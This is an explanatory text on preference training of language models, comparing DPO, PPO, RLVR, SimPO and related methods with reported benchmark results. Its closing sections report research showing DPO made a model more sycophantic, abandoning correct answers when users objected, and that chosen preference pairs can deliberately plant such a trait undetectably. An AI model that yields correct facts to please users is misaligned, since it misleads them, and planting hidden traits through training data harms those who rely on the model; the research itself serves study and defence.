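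Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison by training Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. They used the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also far more likely than DPO-trained ones to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of the gain.

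The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 rated each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the average of those ratings determined which response was labelled as preferred. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore probably gain more from better preference pairs than from switching to PPO.

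PPO also takes more computing time than DPO. The Allen Institute for AI compared the two methods on the same prompts while developing Tülu 3, its next open chat model. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO scored slightly lower, but the developers hadn't tuned its reward model and thought more effort might have put it ahead. They chose DPO for learning preferences and kept PPO for tasks where a program could check the answer.

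### Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task, a program checks the result, and correct attempts earn a reward. RLVR needs no learned reward model, so it avoids many of the errors that come with one, but it works only where correctness is easy to check.

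The institute followed the same order for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives some of the scores that *Olmo 3* (2025) reports for the 32-billion-parameter chat model after each stage.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
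| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO gave the largest gain in chat, but reinforcement learning then reversed some of it. Reinforcement learning gave the largest gain on the hardest maths. The safety score was highest after supervised fine-tuning.

The developers tested whether reinforcement learning could produce the same gains without DPO, which a table of successive stages can't show. They used the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. Its average score was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, so a difference of a point may be noise.

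The advantage of starting reinforcement learning from a DPO model depended on the task. When reinforcement learning targeted a skill directly, both starting points often led to about the same level. Reinforcement learning did little to improve results on tests such as AlpacaEval, so the DPO model kept its lead there. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at an AIME problem was right, so it had done more than make existing good answers more frequent. This helps reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

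Olmo 3 was unusual among open reasoning models in using DPO to improve reasoning, since most skipped preference training. Developers still disagree about this in 2026:

- *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open multimodal model, describes tests of offline DPO, a length-normalised version and online DPO, and of ways to combine offline and online training.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses reinforcement learning against an open reward model for open-ended questions. Its developers rejected DPO because they wanted the reward to apply to the model's own responses.
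- The Mellum 2 models go straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt has a programmatic check, so a learned reward would only add noise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also says that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agents. It argues that preference training improves taste much more than correctness. Olmo 3's maths scores are a counterexample, but the responses in its preference pairs differed in reasoning ability as well as taste.

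### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

The developers of Olmo 3 took preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and dispreferred ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model in the same family. They used no judge and assumed the larger model's response was better. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the preferred responses alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

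This approach comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could already write a better response than either. Their simplest test used the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Headings after training |
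|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 headings | none used | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings over fewer, and it ended up turning almost every word into a heading.

The correspondence between rewards and policies explains why. By Pukdee and colleagues' result, the reward that fits pairs from two models is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ wrote the preferred responses and p₋ the dispreferred ones. The optimal policy is then

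π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x))^(1/β)

Only the ratio of the two models' probabilities matters, not how good either model is. The exponent can greatly magnify a small difference. Suppose the two models are identical except that one includes a table in 2% of its answers and the other in 1%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the trained model's odds of including a table by about 1,100. Real training moves the model in this direction but stops long before the odds change that much.

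Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The original recipe used responses from models that included some with 72 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o rated those responses at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers instead paired responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and treated the larger model's response as the better one. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time.

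To find out how large the difference must be, they trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the preferred response helped mainly when it was much worse than what the trained model could write, and added little once it was about as good.

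Training on two pairings made the model worse. In these, the preferred response came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses were much better than the trained model's own, and both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, a harmful case of likelihood displacement.

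They also proved, for a simple classifier, that training a stronger student to prefer a weak teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's usually improves the student. The difference between the teachers points towards the truth, while their errors point in directions mostly unrelated to the student's and so do little damage at first. After too many training steps, the student learns those errors too.

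The Olmo 3 developers found the same need for contrast when they used GPT-4.1 to choose between responses. The responses in each pair came from newer, better models and were too similar, so the resulting data produced worse results than an older dataset. They fixed this by always including responses from weak models and using the worst response as the dispreferred one.

### Settings that matter

In principle β alone controls how far the policy moves from the reference, but in practice the learning rate and the number of passes through the data matter just as much. *Tulu 3* includes a small test on UltraFeedback, using a model that scored 55.7 before preference training. The runs below use a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response.

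| β | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Training for three passes at β = 5 made the model worse. Raising β, lowering the learning rate and stopping after one pass all helped, presumably because each keeps the policy closer to the reference. Only the last two settings beat the starting model. Ordinary DPO, with β = 0.1 and three passes, scored 55.2, and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5.

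Because this version divides by response length, a β of 5 is equivalent to the usual 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens and to 0.01 for one of 500 tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the same version with β = 5 for seven of eight models and 0.5 for the other.

Learning rates for DPO are very low, but the best value varies by model. The final Tülu 3 models used 5 × 10⁻⁷ at 8 billion parameters and 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 70 billion. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 2 × 10⁻⁶ was the best of five rates tested, ten times the rate for the larger Tülu model.

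More data isn't always better. For Tülu 3, adding new prompts helped, but pairing up more responses to the same prompts did not. For Olmo 3, scores could fall as the dataset grew, so the developers tuned its size like any other setting. Adding more programming prompts also lowered Olmo 3's programming scores. The choice of AI judge made little difference in the Tülu 3 tests, where average scores with five judges ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

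On-policy pairs, in which at least one response comes from the model that DPO will train, usually help. Adding them to Tülu 3's data improved the model's average score. Yan and colleagues found that on-policy pairs worked best and that mixing in responses from other models weakened DPO. But Geng and colleagues matched the results of the Tülu 3 data without any on-policy responses. A large, consistent difference in quality between the paired responses can apparently make up for the lack of on-policy data.

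### Length

DPO-trained models tend to write long answers, partly because of the preference data. Human and AI judges often prefer longer responses. Pairs that treat a large model's response as better than a small model's have the same bias without any judge, since larger models tend to write more.

The form of the loss may also encourage longer responses. A log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small change at each token adds up to more in a longer response. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the log ratio rises by 3 for a response of 300 tokens and by 1 for one of 100. When preferred responses are usually longer, the model can reduce the loss by raising every token's log-probability, without learning why those responses are better.

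The Olmo 3 developers filtered their chat and multi-turn data by length, keeping only pairs whose two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. They didn't apply this filter to other pairs because longer answers helped with reasoning. Length is also a problem outside DPO. The *Rufus-Air* developers saw answers grow longer during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on outcomes, without becoming correspondingly more useful.

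The Tülu 3 developers changed the loss instead, using the average log ratio per token. This weakens the link to RLHF, because the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel. Dividing by length leaves

β log Z(x) × (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The term disappears only if the two responses are equally long or log Z(x) happens to be zero. The length-normalised loss ignores it, so its solution is generally not the policy that two-stage RLHF is meant to find.

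### SimPO and other losses without a reference policy

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, goes further. It divides by length and also drops the reference policy:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

The reward of a response is now β times its average log-probability per token, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. Suppose the preferred response has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −120, and the dispreferred one has 45 tokens and a log-probability of −135. The averages are −2 and −3. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the number inside σ is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the loss is 0.31.

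SimPO needs less memory than DPO because it doesn't use a reference model. It also directly trains the model to give preferred responses a higher probability per token than dispreferred ones, but DPO can reach its optimum while the model still gives the dispreferred response a higher probability.

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. But in the Tülu 3 test on UltraFeedback, two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, below both DPO and the starting model, although more tuning might have helped. *RiboPO* (2025) reports that DPO was consistently better than SimPO at designing RNA molecules that fold into a given shape, and attributes this to DPO's reference policy. Geng and colleagues found that delta learning also worked with SimPO.

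SimPO has no reference policy and therefore no KL penalty, so β no longer sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If SimPO dropped only the reference, a form of the correspondence would survive, because its reward would be the implicit reward for a reference that treats all responses as equally likely. But SimPO also divides by response length, which removes this correspondence. Only the starting point, a low learning rate and early stopping keep the model close to what it learned in supervised fine-tuning. These may be enough, but there is no theorem establishing which policy training should reach.

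Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) keeps the reference policy but learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference policy and combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage by adding a term to the supervised loss that compares the two responses in each pair.

### Training without a separate reward model

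In two-stage RLHF, developers train the reward model before the policy, so they can first test whether it favours flattery or penalises refusals, and correct it. In DPO, the reward and the policy change together, so developers may not notice a fault in the reward until the model is finished. The implicit reward can score other responses, but it is often less reliable than a separate reward model when the wording changes.

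Inspecting a reward model does not always show how good a policy it will produce, though. Ivison and colleagues raised a reward model's score on *RewardBench* from 61.0 to 79.8 by adding training data, but the policy trained on it did slightly worse on average (61.6 against 62.2).

Developers can also reuse a separate reward model. The *Rufus-Air* recipe takes prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, ignores the human labels, and uses an existing open reward model to score the policy's responses. A reward model can be larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters to train their 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school maths rose from 53% to 58%, and performance on other tasks changed little.

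Combining goals is harder with DPO too. With separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, a developer can change how much each counts and retrain without new labels. With ordinary DPO, someone has to decide which goal takes priority in each pair before training. Xu and colleagues used a dataset with labels for both goals, and preferred the more helpful response if both responses were safe and the safer one otherwise.

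### Safety training

DPO can teach a model which requests to refuse using only pairs of responses and a few hours of computing. About a tenth of the prompts in the Olmo 3 chat model's preference data concern safety. But supervised fine-tuning had already taught the models most of their safety behaviour, and DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score only from 89.5 to 89.9 and lowered the larger model's score.

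Xu and colleagues show how much DPO's results depend on the preference pairs. They began with a Llama 2 7B model that had no safety training. The table gives the percentage of its answers that a separate model judged safe, and a helpfulness score relative to a public model. Rows two to five add one change at a time.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond general SFT | 41.6% | −2.62 |
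| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| With SFT on safe answers first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Even when both answers in a pair are unsafe, one is labelled as preferred, so removing such pairs improved both the safety and helpfulness scores. Pairs of safe answers taught the model to be helpful, so removing them made it safer but much less helpful. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but far less helpful. Training on pairs of similar refusals can also make a model refuse less often, through likelihood displacement.

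### Who labelled the pairs, and who wrote them

Preference training also passes on the tastes of the people who label the data. Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on Arena data from 2023, the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. PPO on the same data reduced it less, to 79.4. With DPO on the 2024 Arena data, the score fell to 58.1. They suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. DPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset raised the score to 93.1.

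*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that, unlike these, is not easy to find by reading the data. The researchers asked models factual questions that the models answered correctly, then had the user object, for example by saying that the answer was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

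The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. The behaviour came from the choice of models that wrote the responses. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses in about half the data, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the dispreferred ones. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and dispreferred labels reduced this to 0.6%.

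The formula for delta learning predicts this. If the reward is log(p₊/p₋), the trained model learns every consistent difference between the two models, including ones nobody intended to teach. The trained model's rate of giving in varied across 15 pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of that variation. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses had less than half DPO's effect. KTO, ORPO, SimPO and IPO had at least as much effect as DPO, so the problem comes from learning by contrast and not from DPO's particular loss.

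Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs, ranked by how much each seemed to contribute, had only a weak effect, although the ranking method works for other behaviours. Choosing the models more carefully may work better. Pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from the responses of 23 models caused less than half the increase, and the original Tülu 3, whose data also came from many models, gave in slightly less often after DPO than before.

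The same mechanism could let someone plant a trait on purpose. Blank and colleagues selected the pairs most likely to make a model sycophantic. With the Qwen pairs, this worked little better than choosing at random, because the signal was already spread throughout the data. With an older, more varied preference dataset, the selected pairs made the model more sycophantic. A developer who uses someone else's preference data therefore can't rule out such traits by reading the pairs, and has to test the trained model's behaviour too.
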